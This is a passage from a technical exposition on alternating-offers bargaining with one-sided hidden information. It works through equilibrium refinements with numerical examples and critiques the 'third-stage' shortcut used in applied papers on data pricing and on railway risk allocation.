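When the buyer makes all the offers, it learns about the seller only from refusals. In ordinary bargaining the seller also makes counteroffers, and the buyer can draw conclusions from them. A low type, with a reservation price of 300, may ask 660, hoping to pass for a high type, whose reservation price is 500. A high type worries about being mistaken for a low type. Binmore and colleagues point out that a party in a strong position may have to choose a strategy that a weak party would lose too much by copying, because otherwise the other side will not recognise its strength.

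The difficulty arises because both sides make offers. If only the seller made offers, it would ask 800 whatever its type, and the buyer would accept at once. Cramton and his coauthors report that the corresponding outcome is the only sequential equilibrium of the mirrored game, in which an informed buyer makes every offer. The buyer can do no better than against a seller known to be the high type, and that seller would take the whole surplus if it made all the offers. The buyer's uncertainty therefore has no effect on the price, though it can have a very large effect when the two sides alternate offers.

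### Many prices from one suspicious belief

Suppose the seller opens, there is no limit on the number of stages, both parties discount by 0.8, and the buyer's probability for the low type is at most 0.6. If the buyer knew the seller's type, the price would be 577.78 for a low type and 666.67 for a high type. When the buyer does not know, any price between these two can be an equilibrium price. For a price of 620, the strategies are:

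- Both types ask 620 and the buyer accepts.
- If the seller asks any other price, the buyer becomes certain that it faces a low type and never changes its mind. From then on it accepts 577.78 or less and bids 522.22.
- If the buyer refuses 620, its belief does not change, and both parties continue with the prices for a known high type. The buyer bids 633.33, which both types accept, and the seller would ask 666.67.

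A seller that asks for any price other than 620 can get at most 577.78, so neither seller type deviates. A buyer that accepts 620 gains 180, while a buyer that refuses gains 166.67 one stage later, which is worth 133.33 now.

The last part of the plan works only because low types are not too common. Instead of bidding 633.33, the buyer could bid 593.33, the least that a low type would accept if it expected to get 666.67 at the next stage. This would save the buyer 40 if the seller is a low type. A high type would refuse and sell for 666.67 a stage later, which would cost the buyer 60. The lower bid is therefore better for the buyer only if the probability of a low type is above 0.6.

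The same threats can produce delay if the parties are more patient. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller making the first offer to a buyer who knows its type asks 556.41 if it is a low type and 653.85 if it is a high type. Suppose the seller asks 800 and the buyer bids 300 for four stages, and at stage five the seller asks 617 and the buyer accepts. If the seller lowers its price early, the buyer takes it for a low type and will pay no more than 556.41. If the buyer raises its bid early, it ends up paying 646.15, the price it would offer a known high type.

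A low-type seller gains the equivalent of 258.20 by waiting and 256.41 by selling at once for 556.41, so it waits. At stage two, the buyer also waits, because waiting is worth 156.90 to it and raising its bid is worth 153.85. The two seller types behave identically throughout, so the buyer learns nothing during the delay. The delay destroys more than 18 percent of the gains from trade.

At a discount factor of 0.8, this standoff is impossible. A low type can get 277.78 immediately by asking 577.78, and the buyer can get the equivalent of 133.33 by bidding 633.33 at stage two. Together they would need 411.11, but a single stage of delay cuts the surplus from 500 to 400. As the discount factor approaches 1, however, the two amounts approach 250 and 150, a total of only 400. So even when the parties can exchange offers very quickly, they may waste nearly a fifth of the surplus before they agree.

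### When the seller's patience is the secret

In the best-known model of this kind, from chapter 5 of Osborne and Rubinstein's book, the informed party's cost of waiting is private and its reservation price is public. Binmore and colleagues give a shorter version in which the informed party responds to the first offer. In the mirrored example here, the seller is the informed party, and both sides know that the good is worth 800 to the buyer and 300 to the seller. Each stage of delay has a fixed cost of 20 for the buyer, 30 for an impatient seller and 10 for a patient one. Only the seller knows whether it is patient.

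This difference of 20 per stage greatly affects the price, because with fixed costs the party that loses less by waiting takes almost everything. If the buyer opens, it pays 300 when it knows that the seller is impatient and 790 when it knows that the seller is patient.

When the buyer is unsure of the seller's type but puts the probability of impatience at 0.8 or less, any price P from 310 to 780 can be an equilibrium opening bid that both types accept. A seller that refuses P is supposed to ask P + 20, which the buyer will accept to avoid another stage of delay. If the seller asks anything else, the buyer again concludes that it is impatient, and the most it can then get is 320. For a patient seller, 320 one stage later is worth the same as 310 now, so the range starts at 310. It stops at 780 because the buyer would not pay more than 800 in the next stage.

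The limit is 0.8 because the buyer is tempted to bid less than P. An impatient seller that expects to get P + 20 after another stage will accept P − 10. A patient seller will refuse that bid, and the buyer will then pay 20 more than P and lose another 20 through the delay. Bidding low therefore gains the buyer 10 if the seller is impatient and loses it 40 if the seller is patient, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of impatience is above 0.8. Above 0.8, the buyer does very well in every sequential equilibrium. At 0.9, for example, it expects to gain at least 495 of the 500.

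There are also separating equilibria when the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. In one, the buyer bids 500. An impatient seller accepts, and a patient one refuses and asks 530, which the buyer pays. An impatient seller does not copy the patient one because the extra 30 would only cover its cost of waiting.

Binmore and colleagues then construct a long standoff in which, if either party deviates, both switch to an equilibrium that favours the other. Suppose the parties plan to trade at 550 after eight stages in which the seller asks 800 and the buyer bids 300. If the buyer gives in early, they switch to the equilibrium with a price of 780, and if the seller does, they switch to the one with a price of 310. The buyer nets 90 by holding out and would get 20 by giving in. An impatient seller nets only 10, because waiting costs it 240 of its 250 gain, but giving in would leave it with nothing.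 If the stages become shorter, each one costs less and the parties can hold out for proportionally more of them, so the dispute's length in days does not shrink to zero.

### Taking a counteroffer as evidence of strength

Such equilibria depend on the buyer interpreting every unexpected move in the way most favorable to itself. In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, Rubinstein (1985) restricted what the uninformed party may believe, proved that the outcome is then typically unique, and showed how that outcome depends on the prior.

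The fixed-cost example illustrates the main restriction. Suppose the buyer bids 500 and the seller unexpectedly refuses and asks 520. Even if the buyer agreed, an impatient seller would lose 10 overall, since it would receive 20 more but lose 30 by waiting. A patient seller would gain 10, so the buyer must conclude that the seller is patient. If the seller asks 540 instead, both types would gain, so the buyer may not raise its probability that the seller is patient. In addition, a buyer who is certain of the seller's type never changes its mind, and the buyer's own deviations do not alter its beliefs.

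These rules leave one outcome for every prior, except at the borders between the ranges:

| Buyer's probability that the seller is impatient | Buyer's opening bid | Impatient seller | Patient seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 790 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 770 | Accepts | Refuses and sells for 800 |
| Above 0.8 | 300 | Accepts | Refuses and sells for 330 |

Low pooling prices disappear because a patient seller can now refuse them and ask for almost 30 more, and the buyer will believe that the seller is patient and pay the higher price. This pushes the price up to the buyer's limit of 800.

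The price falls abruptly at 0.8 because the buyer becomes willing to refuse 800. Refusing costs it 20, but it can then bid 770, which gains it 30 if the seller is impatient and loses it another 20 if the seller is patient. The average net gain is positive only if the probability of impatience is above 0.8. Once the seller cannot get 800, an impatient seller will accept less than 770, which makes refusing still more attractive to the buyer, and the price keeps falling until it reaches 300. A buyer who puts the probability of impatience at 0.79 expects to gain about 20, and one who puts it at 0.81 expects about 490.

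Discounting produces a gentler switch. Suppose the buyer's discount factor is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.8 if it is impatient or 0.9 if it is patient. Let w be the buyer's probability that the seller is impatient. When w is high, the buyer makes a bid that only an impatient seller accepts, and a patient seller replies with a price that the buyer accepts. Two conditions determine these prices. An impatient seller must be indifferent between the bid and the counteroffer one stage later, and the counteroffer must be the highest price that the buyer would accept if its belief were still w. A higher price would appeal to both types, so it would not persuade the buyer of anything. The results are

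bid = 700 − 177.78w

counteroffer = 800 − 222.22w

At w = 0.8, the buyer bids 557.78 and a patient seller asks 622.22. The buyer's expected gain is 277.78w, or 222.22. The buyer could instead bid 621.43, the price for a seller known to be patient, which both types would accept, for a certain gain of 178.57. The two gains are equal when w is about 0.643. Above that value the buyer tries to separate the types, and below it the buyer pays the patient seller's price.

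Rubinstein himself later joined Binmore and colleagues in warning against relying on the rule, despite its intuitive appeal. They write that the theory of such restrictions "lacks any firmly grounded guiding principles" and that it is too early to recommend any of them for general use.

### Other restrictions on beliefs

Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry proposed a more general rule in 1986, called perfect sequential equilibrium. When the seller names an unexpected price, the buyer looks for a group of seller types that would gain from naming that price if the buyer believed it came from exactly that group. If there is one, the buyer must believe the seller belongs to it and keep the relative odds of the types in the group unchanged.

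Grossman and Perry applied the rule to alternating offers with a hidden reservation price. In the mirrored version, with an informed seller, sellers with the lowest reservation prices accept the buyer's bid. Those in the middle reject it and ask a price that the buyer accepts. Those with the highest ask a price they know the buyer will refuse, and the process repeats with the remaining types. Counteroffers, like bids, therefore separate sellers by reservation price.

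The main objection is that such an equilibrium may not exist. According to Cramton and his coauthors, it does not exist in the alternating-offers game when the discount factor is high enough. This case matters most for the Coase conjecture, which concerns what happens as offers become very frequent. Binmore and colleagues, however, judge that the rule seems to give plausible outcomes in the bargaining models where an equilibrium exists.

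In Sushil Bikhchandani's 1992 model, a fixed cost of delay is private information, as in the example above. Bikhchandani is among those who tried to adapt to bargaining with many rounds of offers the tests developed for simple signalling games, in which the informed party moves once and the other party replies. Cramton and his coauthors call the resulting criteria necessarily ad hoc and note that different criteria have led to different predictions. Bikhchandani's rule, like Grossman and Perry's, does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

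Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere took a different approach in 1998, which they call assuredly perfect equilibrium. Like sequential equilibrium, it relies on trembles, but it assumes that strong types are infinitely more likely to tremble than weak ones. The buyer must therefore infer a high type from an unexpected price, unless a low type would do as well by naming that price as it does in equilibrium. In the running example, this rule eliminates every price from 577.78 to 666.67 except 666.67. If the expected price were 620, either type could ask 650, and the buyer would believe it faced a high type and pay.

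An equilibrium of this kind always exists in finite games. For two types and alternating offers, Ausubel and Deneckere proved that it is unique except in borderline cases. Cramton and his coauthors, who include both of them, give formulas for patient enough parties. In the running example, the formulas apply if the discount factor is above about 0.86. At 0.9, with the buyer opening, they give these prices:

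| Buyer's probability for the low type | Buyer's successive bids | Price a high type finally gets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 642.11 | 642.11 |
| 0.6 to 0.732 | 622.11 | 657.89 |
| 0.732 to 0.883 | 560.91, 622.11 | 657.89 |
| Above 0.883 | 536.84, then 560.91 or 622.11 at random, and so on up to 622.11 | 657.89 |

Suppose 80 of every 100 sellers are low types. The buyer bids 560.91, and 50 of the low types accept. The remaining 30 low types and the 20 high types refuse and ask a price they know the buyer will not pay, such as 800. At stage three, the buyer bids 622.11, and the other 30 low types accept. At stage four, the high types ask 657.89, the same price they would ask if the buyer had known their type from the start, and the buyer pays it.

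Although the seller can name any price, it uses its early turns only to delay. A low type that made a serious counteroffer would reveal its type and get the lowest price available. A high type cannot prove its type by naming a price, because a low type would ask for the same one, so it can only wait.

Trade is less efficient here when the seller can also make offers. If only the buyer made offers, with the same prior and discount factor, it would bid 480 and then 500, and delay would destroy 6 of the expected surplus of 460. With alternating offers, delay destroys about 45. If only the seller made offers, the parties would trade at once and lose no surplus. So efficiency does not rise steadily as the informed party gains bargaining power, contrary to a common belief.

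The delay still becomes negligible when offers are very frequent. At a discount factor of 0.9, the parties in the example trade within six stages whatever the prior. More patient parties may need more stages, but for any given prior the number stays below a limit that does not depend on the discount factor.

The drawback of this approach is its assumption that sellers with high reservation prices tremble, or make mistakes, more often. Nothing in the bargaining itself supports this. The assumption rules out a buyer who always suspects a weak seller by requiring one who nearly always infers a strong one. The uniqueness result also concerns games with a deadline at which the informed party makes the last offer, and the prices above are the limit as that deadline moves further into the future.

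### Proving strength by waiting

In all these models, the seller must reply to a refused bid at the next stage. Anat Admati and Motty Perry changed this rule in 1987. In their model, a party that refuses an offer chooses how long to wait before making its own, and during that time it can neither make nor receive offers.

In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a buyer who is confident enough that it faces a low type, the buyer opens at 522.22, the price it would bid to a seller known to be a low type. A low type accepts. A high type refuses, waits for a while and then asks 666.67, the price it would ask if the buyer knew its type, and the buyer accepts. The wait has to be just long enough to stop low types from copying the high type. A low type gains 222.22 by accepting 522.22 and would gain 366.67 by selling for 666.67, so the wait must reduce the value of a gain to 222.22/366.67,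 or about 61 percent, of its immediate value. That takes a little over two stages.

A high type loses less by waiting, so a delay can be worthwhile for it but not for a low type. Even as the time between offers shrinks to zero and the two prices approach 550 and 650, the delay must still destroy 100/350, or about 29 percent, of the value of trade with a high type. When the buyer is less confident, there are several equilibria, and if the low type is unlikely enough, the buyer bids the high type's price.

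The wait is even longer in the fixed-cost version. A buyer who thinks the seller is impatient with probability above 0.8 bids 300. A patient seller refuses and waits 500/30, or nearly 17, stages before asking 800. An impatient seller would lose the whole surplus of 500 by waiting that long.

The equilibrium depends on the seller being unable to hear from the buyer while it waits. As soon as a high type chooses the long delay, the buyer knows its type, and both would be better off trading at 666.67 immediately. Cramton and his coauthors point out that if the parties could talk again any earlier, the low type would have reason to choose the same delay, which would then no longer reveal the seller's type. In the ordinary alternating-offers game, the types do not separate this way under Ausubel and Deneckere's rule.

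### Stationary strategies and very fast offers

Faruk Gul and Hugo Sonnenschein argued in 1988 that hidden information about one side cannot explain long delays if the parties can make offers quickly. Their model has an uninformed seller and a buyer whose reservation price could be anywhere in a range, with every possible buyer certain to gain from trade. In mirrored form, they restrict sequential equilibrium in three ways:

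1. The seller does not change its behaviour unless the buyer's belief changes.
2. The lower the reservation prices that the buyer still considers possible, the less it bids.
3. The seller's counteroffers can affect the buyer's belief only at stages where the buyer is supposed to accept at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the probability that the talks last longer than any fixed time, however short, approaches zero as the interval between offers shrinks. In the fixed-cost example, the first condition alone ensures that the parties agree by the second stage. This rules out the eight-stage standoff, which requires the parties to keep changing their behavior even though the buyer learns nothing.

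Binmore and colleagues do not accept that this result settles the matter, because it depends heavily on the first condition, stationarity, which they also object to in Rubinstein's original game. They suggest that real delays may come as much from doubts about the other side's rationality as from doubts about its preferences.

Ausubel and Deneckere found in 1992 that when strategies are stationary, the informed party makes almost no serious offers. Suppose the seller's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from 300 to 800. A seller who asks a price the buyer might accept reveals that its reservation price is fairly low. The buyer can then hold out for about half the surplus from trading with the highest-reservation-price seller who would have asked that price. If the seller instead asks a price the buyer would never accept, the buyer infers a higher reservation price and soon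 bids close to 800. When offers are frequent, every type of seller does better by asking the unacceptable price.

Cramton and his coauthors call this the Silence Theorem. For evenly spread reservation prices, it holds when the discount factor is above 0.839, slightly above the 0.8 in the running example. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, offers less than 21 months apart meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the buyer does not randomise, and that it holds the same belief after any two counteroffers it is certain to refuse. The bargaining then works almost as if only the buyer made offers, at intervals twice as long.

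### Offering a menu

So far each offer has been a single price. If a deal covers more than price, a party can offer a menu of options and let the other side choose one. The choice reveals the chooser's type only once the deal is done, so it cannot weaken the chooser's position in later bargaining.

In 2003, Roman Inderst studied an alternating-offers game in which both sides can propose menus of deals, each specifying a payment and a second variable, such as quantity. For some parameter values, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which the parties agree on efficient terms in the first period. Each type prefers the deal it would have got if the other side had known its type to the other type's deal, so neither has a reason to pose as the other. Arijit Sen had found a unique equilibrium in a similar two-type game in 2000, but only by using Grossman and Perry's restriction on beliefs.

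Pęski (2019), in *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms*, obtains uniqueness for any number of types without restricting beliefs. Two players divide a pie that is part chocolate and part strawberry. Both players know how much the first player likes each part, but only the second player knows its own tastes. Either player can propose an allocation, a menu of allocations or a more complicated procedure, such as having one player divide the pie and the other choose.

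As offers become very frequent, in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium the uninformed player proposes the menu it likes best among those that give every type of the other player at least what that type would get if its tastes were known. Suppose the players are dividing a pie that is part chocolate and part strawberry. Chocolate makes up 60 percent of the pie's value to the uninformed player, and the other player cares about only one flavour, but the uninformed player does not know which. The menu then lets the other player choose between five-sixths of the chocolate and all of the strawberry.

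Pęski notes that this is the opposite of what the Coase conjecture would suggest, since the uninformed player does as well as if it could commit to the best such menu. Gyu Ho Wang had reached a similar conclusion in 1998 for two types and an uninformed party that makes all the offers. Both results assume that accepting an offer ends the bargaining. When Bruno Strulovici assumed in 2017 that an accepted offer becomes the starting point for further talks, the Coase conjecture held again.

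More elaborate offers remove the multiplicity of equilibria because they protect the informed player from the uninformed player's suspicious beliefs. If the players can propose only single allocations, there may be many equilibria, including one in which every type of the informed player gets the worst payoff that any belief about its tastes could give it. But suppose the informed player can propose a set of menus, from which the uninformed player picks one and the informed player then picks an allocation from that menu. The set can include a menu that the uninformed player would accept even with a suspicious belief, and that still contains an allocation good enough for the informed player's true tastes.

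This protection does not extend to every kind of hidden information. With three or more flavours, Pęski constructs an equilibrium in which some types get less than they would if their tastes were known. The result also relies on the types having different tastes, with none simply weaker than the others. A seller with a reservation price of 300 is weaker than one with a reservation price of 500, since the buyer would always rather face the first. Both would also choose the highest price from a menu, so to separate them the buyer would need to vary something besides the price, such as the chance that the sale goes through.

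## The third-stage method applied to an unknown reservation price

When the seller's reservation price is hidden, a solution has to determine the buyer's beliefs and the prices together. Some applied papers instead cite Harsanyi, put a probability into each side's payoff, set the stage-one price equal to the stage-three price, and solve the equation as if both reservation prices were known. The resulting formula includes beliefs and is convenient for software, but in general it does not give an equilibrium price.

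Mi, Han and Chen (2025) write out such a derivation in full in *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets*. They want to price datasets for training machine-learning models on a platform where one seller may own data that nobody else has. The buyers form an alliance and bargain with each seller by alternating offers. The seller makes the first offer, and the alliance does not know the seller's reservation price.

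### The derivation step by step

Let B be the buyer's reservation price, S the seller's, and d a common discount factor, although Mi and colleagues allow the two sides' discount factors to differ. They add a margin a, such that the buyer knows from earlier research that the seller will not go below (1 + a)S, and a probability for each stage, p₁, p₂ and so on, that the seller asks a high price.

In the running example, the low type has S = 300. With a = 0.2, its lowest price is 360. Let p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.35.

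1. **Payoffs at each stage (equations 15 to 17).** If the buyer accepts P₁, its payoff is p₁(B − P₁) + (1 − p₁)(B − (1 + a)S). With these numbers, that is 0.7 × (800 − P₁) + 0.3 × 440, or 692 − 0.7P₁. The payoffs at stages two and three have the same form, with their own probabilities and prices, and with discounting.
2. **The buyer's offer at stage two (equations 18 to 20).** The buyer offers just enough to make the seller indifferent between accepting and waiting for P₃. The offer is P₂ = S + d(P₃ − S), or 60 + 0.8P₃.
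3. **What that offer is worth to the buyer (equation 21).** The buyer expects 0.35 × (740 − 0.8P₃) + 0.65 × 440, or 545 − 0.28P₃. At stage one this is worth 436 − 0.224P₃.
4. **The condition at stage one (equations 22 and 23).** The seller raises its opening price until the buyer is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so 692 − 0.7P₁ = 436 − 0.224P₃.
5. **The third-stage step (equation 24).** The seller makes the offer at both stages, so Mi and colleagues conclude that "the price P in these stages is the same". Setting P₁ = P₃ = P gives P = 256/0.476 = 537.82.

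That is the answer if one does the algebra correctly. The equations as printed give different ones.

### Two slips in the algebra

Equation 21 multiplies the stage-three price by p₂ because the buyer expects to pay its own offer only with that probability. Equation 23 omits this factor from both sides. Its left side is p₁P₁ − d²P₃ but should be p₁P₁ − p₂d²P₃.

To compare the versions, let

K = (1 − d)B + [a(p₁ − 1) + d(1 + a(1 − p₂)) − 1]S

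which is 113.2 here. The correct solution is

P = S + K / (p₁ − p₂d²)

while equation 23 leads to P = S + K/(p₁ − d²). Equation 24 keeps that wrong denominator and also multiplies the square bracket by B instead of S.

There are two smaller inconsistencies. Equation 21 omits the discount for reaching stage two, which equation 23 restores. The text just before equation 22 gives the buyer's stage-one payoff as B − P₁, but equation 23 uses the weighted payoff from equation 15. Using B − P₁ instead leads to yet another price.

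| Version | Price with p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.35 | Price with p₁ = p₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equation 24 as printed | 886.67 | 300.00 |
| Solved from equation 23 as printed | 2,186.67 | 577.78 |
| Corrected | 537.82 | 577.78 |
| Corrected, with B − P₁ at stage one | 469.07 | 577.78 |

When the buyer knows the seller's reservation price with certainty, the formula should reproduce Rubinstein's price of 577.78. Equation 24 does not, because the two terms in B cancel and the price equals the seller's reservation price whatever the discount factors. Equation 23 gives the right price, but only because its missing factor of p₂ makes no difference when p₂ is 1.

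When the buyer is uncertain about the seller's reservation price, equation 23 can give a price of 2,187 for a good worth 800 to the buyer. The denominator is only 0.06 in that case, and it reaches zero when p₁ is 0.64. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the price is −2,440.

Mi and colleagues may not have used the printed formula in their simulations. They report that the seller's profit rises with p₂. But in the running example, with p₁ at 0.9 as in their simulations, both printed versions of the formula make the price fall as p₂ rises, while the corrected version makes it rise.

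### What the corrected formula still gets wrong

The corrected price of 537.82 is lower than the 577.78 that a low type would get from a buyer who knew its type. With the same probabilities, the corrected formula has a high type ask 672.27. A buyer would refuse that even if it were sure of facing a high type, because it could do better by bidding 633.33 at the next stage. Both 537.82 and 672.27 fall outside the range from 577.78 to 666.67 that known reservation prices would produce. Correcting the algebra further would not help, because the problem is how the beliefs enter the payoffs.

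A buyer who accepts 537.82 gains 262.18, whichever type of seller it faces. Equation 15 instead puts the gain at 315.53, because it includes a 30 percent chance of paying only 360. But the buyer has already heard the price when it decides. If one uses the price the buyer actually pays at each stage, p₁ and p₂ drop out and the derivation gives 577.78. The beliefs therefore affect this formula only because it averages over prices that nobody is offering.

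This averaging also has a perverse result. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, the buyer thinks a high price unlikely, yet the corrected formula sets its price at 1,000. The buyer expects to pay 360 most of the time, whatever the seller asks, so it has little reason to refuse any offer.

The seller's type matters to the buyer because it affects the chance that the seller accepts a low bid, such as the 593.33 of the last section. Equations 15 to 24 do not include a bid that one type would accept and the other would refuse.

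The buyer's stage-two offer, S + d(P₃ − S), depends on the seller's reservation price, which the buyer is assumed not to know. Under the formula, the buyer offers 490.25 to a low type and 637.82 to a high type. But after the Harsanyi transformation, a buyer who cannot tell the types apart has to make them the same offer. If the opening prices of 537.82 and 672.27 had revealed the seller's type, the buyer's belief would be 0 or 1, not 0.35. The assumptions in fact leave the buyer with no uncertainty, because it knows the margin of 0.2 and the lowest price of 360, and 360/1.2 is 300.

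Mi and colleagues' model involves a related confusion about what is uncertain. In Harsanyi's construction, chance draws the seller's type, and the seller then chooses a price. Mi and colleagues instead assign probabilities to the price the seller will choose, but the solution should determine that price, since the seller chooses it to suit itself.

The beliefs also violate Bayes' rule. Mi and colleagues describe p₂ as a posterior, but in their simulations they draw it at random between 0 and p₁. The seller makes no move between the buyer's refusal of P₁ and its offer of P₂, so the buyer learns nothing new and p₂ should equal p₁. Setting both probabilities to 0.7 in the corrected formula gives a price of 682.54, which is again more than any buyer would pay.

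The third-stage method is valid only if the buyer's beliefs are the same at stages one and three, and here they differ. Mi and colleagues define a probability p₃ for stage three, but it does not appear in their solution. Suppose the probability keeps halving, so that it is 0.175 at stage three and 0.0875 at stage four. The corrected formula then gives a price of 1,092 for a game that starts at stage three, whereas the equation sets the stage-three price equal to the stage-one price of 537.82.

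Finally, the formula does not account for the seller's incentive to pose as the other type. With p₁ = 0.9, the value in the simulations, and p₂ = 0.45, the middle of its range, the corrected formula gives 496.73 for a low type and 653.59 for a high type. If the two types asked these prices, a buyer who heard 653.59 would conclude that it faced a high type and pay. A low type would then also ask 653.59 and gain 353.59 instead of 196.73, so the two prices cannot both be part of an equilibrium.

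None of this affects the paper's main finding, that a seller with exclusive data earns more. In one simulated market, two sellers each hold 30 percent of the data, but only one has a category that no other seller has. That seller's price is 1,497 and its reservation price is 366, while the other's price is 392 and its reservation price is 345. The prices differ because two of the four buyers particularly want the exclusive category and allocate more of their budgets to it. This enlarges the surplus, so the seller would also earn more under Rubinstein's formula for known reservation prices. But the simulations use invented budgets and reservation prices, so they cannot show that real buyers and sellers would trade at these prices.

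### A belief that cancels out

A railway study uses the same shortcut but avoids most of these problems, because the belief in its model never changes and doesn't affect the final result. In *A Risk Allocation Model for PPP High-Speed Railway Projects Using Game Theory*, Li, Pitt and colleagues (2021) ask how a government and a private company should divide the risks of jointly building and running a line. Their case is the Hangzhou–Shaoxing–Taizhou railway in China, which cost more than 44.8 billion yuan. The parties bargain over shares of a burden, so each wants a small share, and each round of delay multiplies a party's burden by a cost coefficient above 1.

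The private company is unsure whether the government will use its stronger position to push an extra part of the risk, t, onto the company after they agree. It puts the probability of this at k in every round. Li and colleagues work back from round three and set the first-round share equal to the third-round share. They attribute setting the shares equal to the Harsanyi transformation, but that transformation does not imply that two rounds are alike. The step comes from Shaked and Sutton's method for known payoffs.

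Let c₁ be the government's cost coefficient and c₂ the company's. After the expected transfer, the government's share of a risk is

(c₂ − 1) / (c₁c₂ − 1)

which contains neither k nor t. For the risk of changes in interest rates, 20 experts gave average values of 1.09 for c₁, 1.18 for c₂, 0.61 for k and 9 percent for t. The formula gives the government 62.89 percent. Li and colleagues first report a share of 68.38 percent, which is higher by 0.61 × 9 = 5.49 points, and then subtract the same 5.49 points as the expected transfer.

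The company expects the government to shift some of the risk, so it bargains in advance for the government to take a larger share, and the two effects cancel exactly. The belief matters so little that an inconsistency in the paper doesn't change the result. For events such as natural disasters, one table puts k at 0.53 and another at 23 percent, but the government ends up with 56.11 percent of that risk either way.

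Li and colleagues conclude that the division depends partly on the probability of a transfer. In their formula, the share written into the agreement depends on this probability, but the burden each side expects to carry does not.

With a constant k, round three looks like round one, so the equation itself is sound. But the model assumes that the government does not know whether it will transfer risk, since it averages the government's burden over both cases. Under the agreed split, a government that knew it would transfer 9 points of the risk would bear 59.38 percent, and one that knew it would transfer none would bear 68.38 percent. The two would accept different counteroffers, so the company could learn from a refusal which one it faced, and its belief would then start to change between rounds.

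### When the shortcut is sound

Setting two prices equal is legitimate if the buyer's belief is the same at both stages and the conditions that apply when both reservation prices are known also hold.

The simplest case is a buyer who is certain of the seller's type and will not change its mind. The game is then Rubinstein's, and the method gives 577.78 or 666.67, depending on which type the buyer believes the seller to be.

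The buyer's belief also stays the same if the two types behave identically. Suppose both ask 666.67 and accept 633.33. The buyer learns nothing from either move. The price solves P = 240 + 0.64P, the equation for a known high type, which does not contain the buyer's probability for the low type. That probability must still be at most 0.6, because otherwise the buyer would gain by bidding lower. Even then, the method finds only one of the many equilibrium prices described in the last section.

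Rubinstein's 1985 model of hidden patience contains a subtler version of this. The same belief appears in both equations that determine the separating prices, so changing the belief changes both prices.

If the belief does move, the solver has to find a price for every belief the buyer might hold, instead of a single price. The solver starts from beliefs at which the bargaining must end and works back to the others, as in the game where only the buyer makes bids. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) extends this kind of induction to a proposer who makes offers to someone with a veto and hidden preferences. The proof finds a critical belief and a chain of offers, each of which leaves one type of veto holder indifferent between accepting it and waiting for the next.

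### Known-price solutions as parts of a larger one

Applied work can still use Rubinstein's formula when information is hidden. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* bases its benchmark for supply-chain bargaining on the formula, but adds the step that the data-pricing paper leaves out. In this benchmark, the buyer is a retailer that privately knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. A deal specifies both a quantity and a payment.

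The construction, which the paper takes from a 2015 model by Feng and colleagues, begins with the deal that each type of buyer would get if the seller knew its demand. The next step is to check whether a high-demand buyer would gain by posing as a low-demand one. That depends on the buyer's patience. When the seller's discount factor is 0.9, the cut-offs for the buyer's discount factor are 0.554 and 0.714. Above 0.714, the buyer reveals its demand and orders the efficient quantity whatever the seller's prior. Below 0.554, a low-demand buyer may have to order less than the efficient quantity to prove its type. The order has to be small enough that a high-demand buyer would do no better by copying it than with the deal it would get if the seller knew its demand.

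The known-information formula is the right answer when the parameters pass the check on posing, and only one of the inputs otherwise. Price-only bargaining in the running example never passes the check, because it has no second term, such as quantity, that could make the high type's deal unattractive to a low type.

In *Ransomware Negotiation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a different method when reservation values are private. In their model, an attacker has encrypted a victim's data, which lose value to the victim as the disruption goes on. If both sides know the attacker's minimum and the victim's maximum, there is a last round in which a deal is still possible, and backward induction starts there. If these limits are private, Zhang and colleagues replace that solution instead of adding a probability to it. They propose a strategy in which the victim chooses at random between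 a low and a high counteroffer, and work out the attacker's best reply. They then design a mechanism, a set of rules that turns the two sides' reported limits into a ransom, and run it as an encrypted computation so that neither side sees the other's report.

But their claim that an attacker does best by reporting its true minimum has a gap. Suppose the victim would pay up to 800, the attacker's minimum is 500, and the mechanism's two adjustable probabilities are 1 and 0.5, which its rules allow. The victim offers 400 and the attacker counters with 800. The victim then either pays 800 or gets its data back for nothing, with equal chances. An honest attacker therefore collects 400 on average for something it values at 500, so it would do better to overstate its minimum and make no deal. Each type's incentives still need to be checked, even without the shortcut.

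### Solving the game by computer

Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. An and colleagues cite results that computers can verify a proposed sequential equilibrium in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, while finding one without random choices is NP-hard even in simple finite games, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Someone with a pricing formula can therefore write down each type's price, the buyer's beliefs and the buyer's replies, and test whether anyone would gain by deviating. The corrected data-pricing formula fails the first test because a low type gains about 157 by asking the high type's price.

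An and colleagues' search algorithm, described earlier, finds every equilibrium in which neither side randomizes and leaves the user to choose among them. It requires a bargaining deadline, which An and colleagues consider more realistic than endless bargaining. They expect the approach to extend to hidden discount factors and to negotiations over several issues.

Ceppi, Gatti and Iuliano, in *Solving Strategic Bargaining with Arbitrary One–Sided Uncertainty*, cover a wider range of hidden features and call the general problem a long-standing open one. An and colleagues report that this earlier algorithm runs out of memory with five possible reservation prices, while their own handles nine. They add that the earlier algorithm returns a single equilibrium, which may be worse for the parties than another. Both teams solve for beliefs and strategies together, so neither has to assume that two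 stages share a price.

A more general tool comes from Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. Their algorithm takes any finite two-player game with hidden information and approximates a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It adapts counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which a program plays a game against itself many times and, at each decision, shifts towards the actions that would have served it better. Konicki and colleagues make two changes:

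- The program evaluates each action using the player's current belief about where in the game it is, instead of weighting by how likely the opponent's play is to lead there.
- After every pass through the game, the program recomputes all the beliefs. It applies Bayes' rule wherever play could have led. Elsewhere it ranks the possible positions by plausibility and spreads the belief evenly over the most plausible ones.

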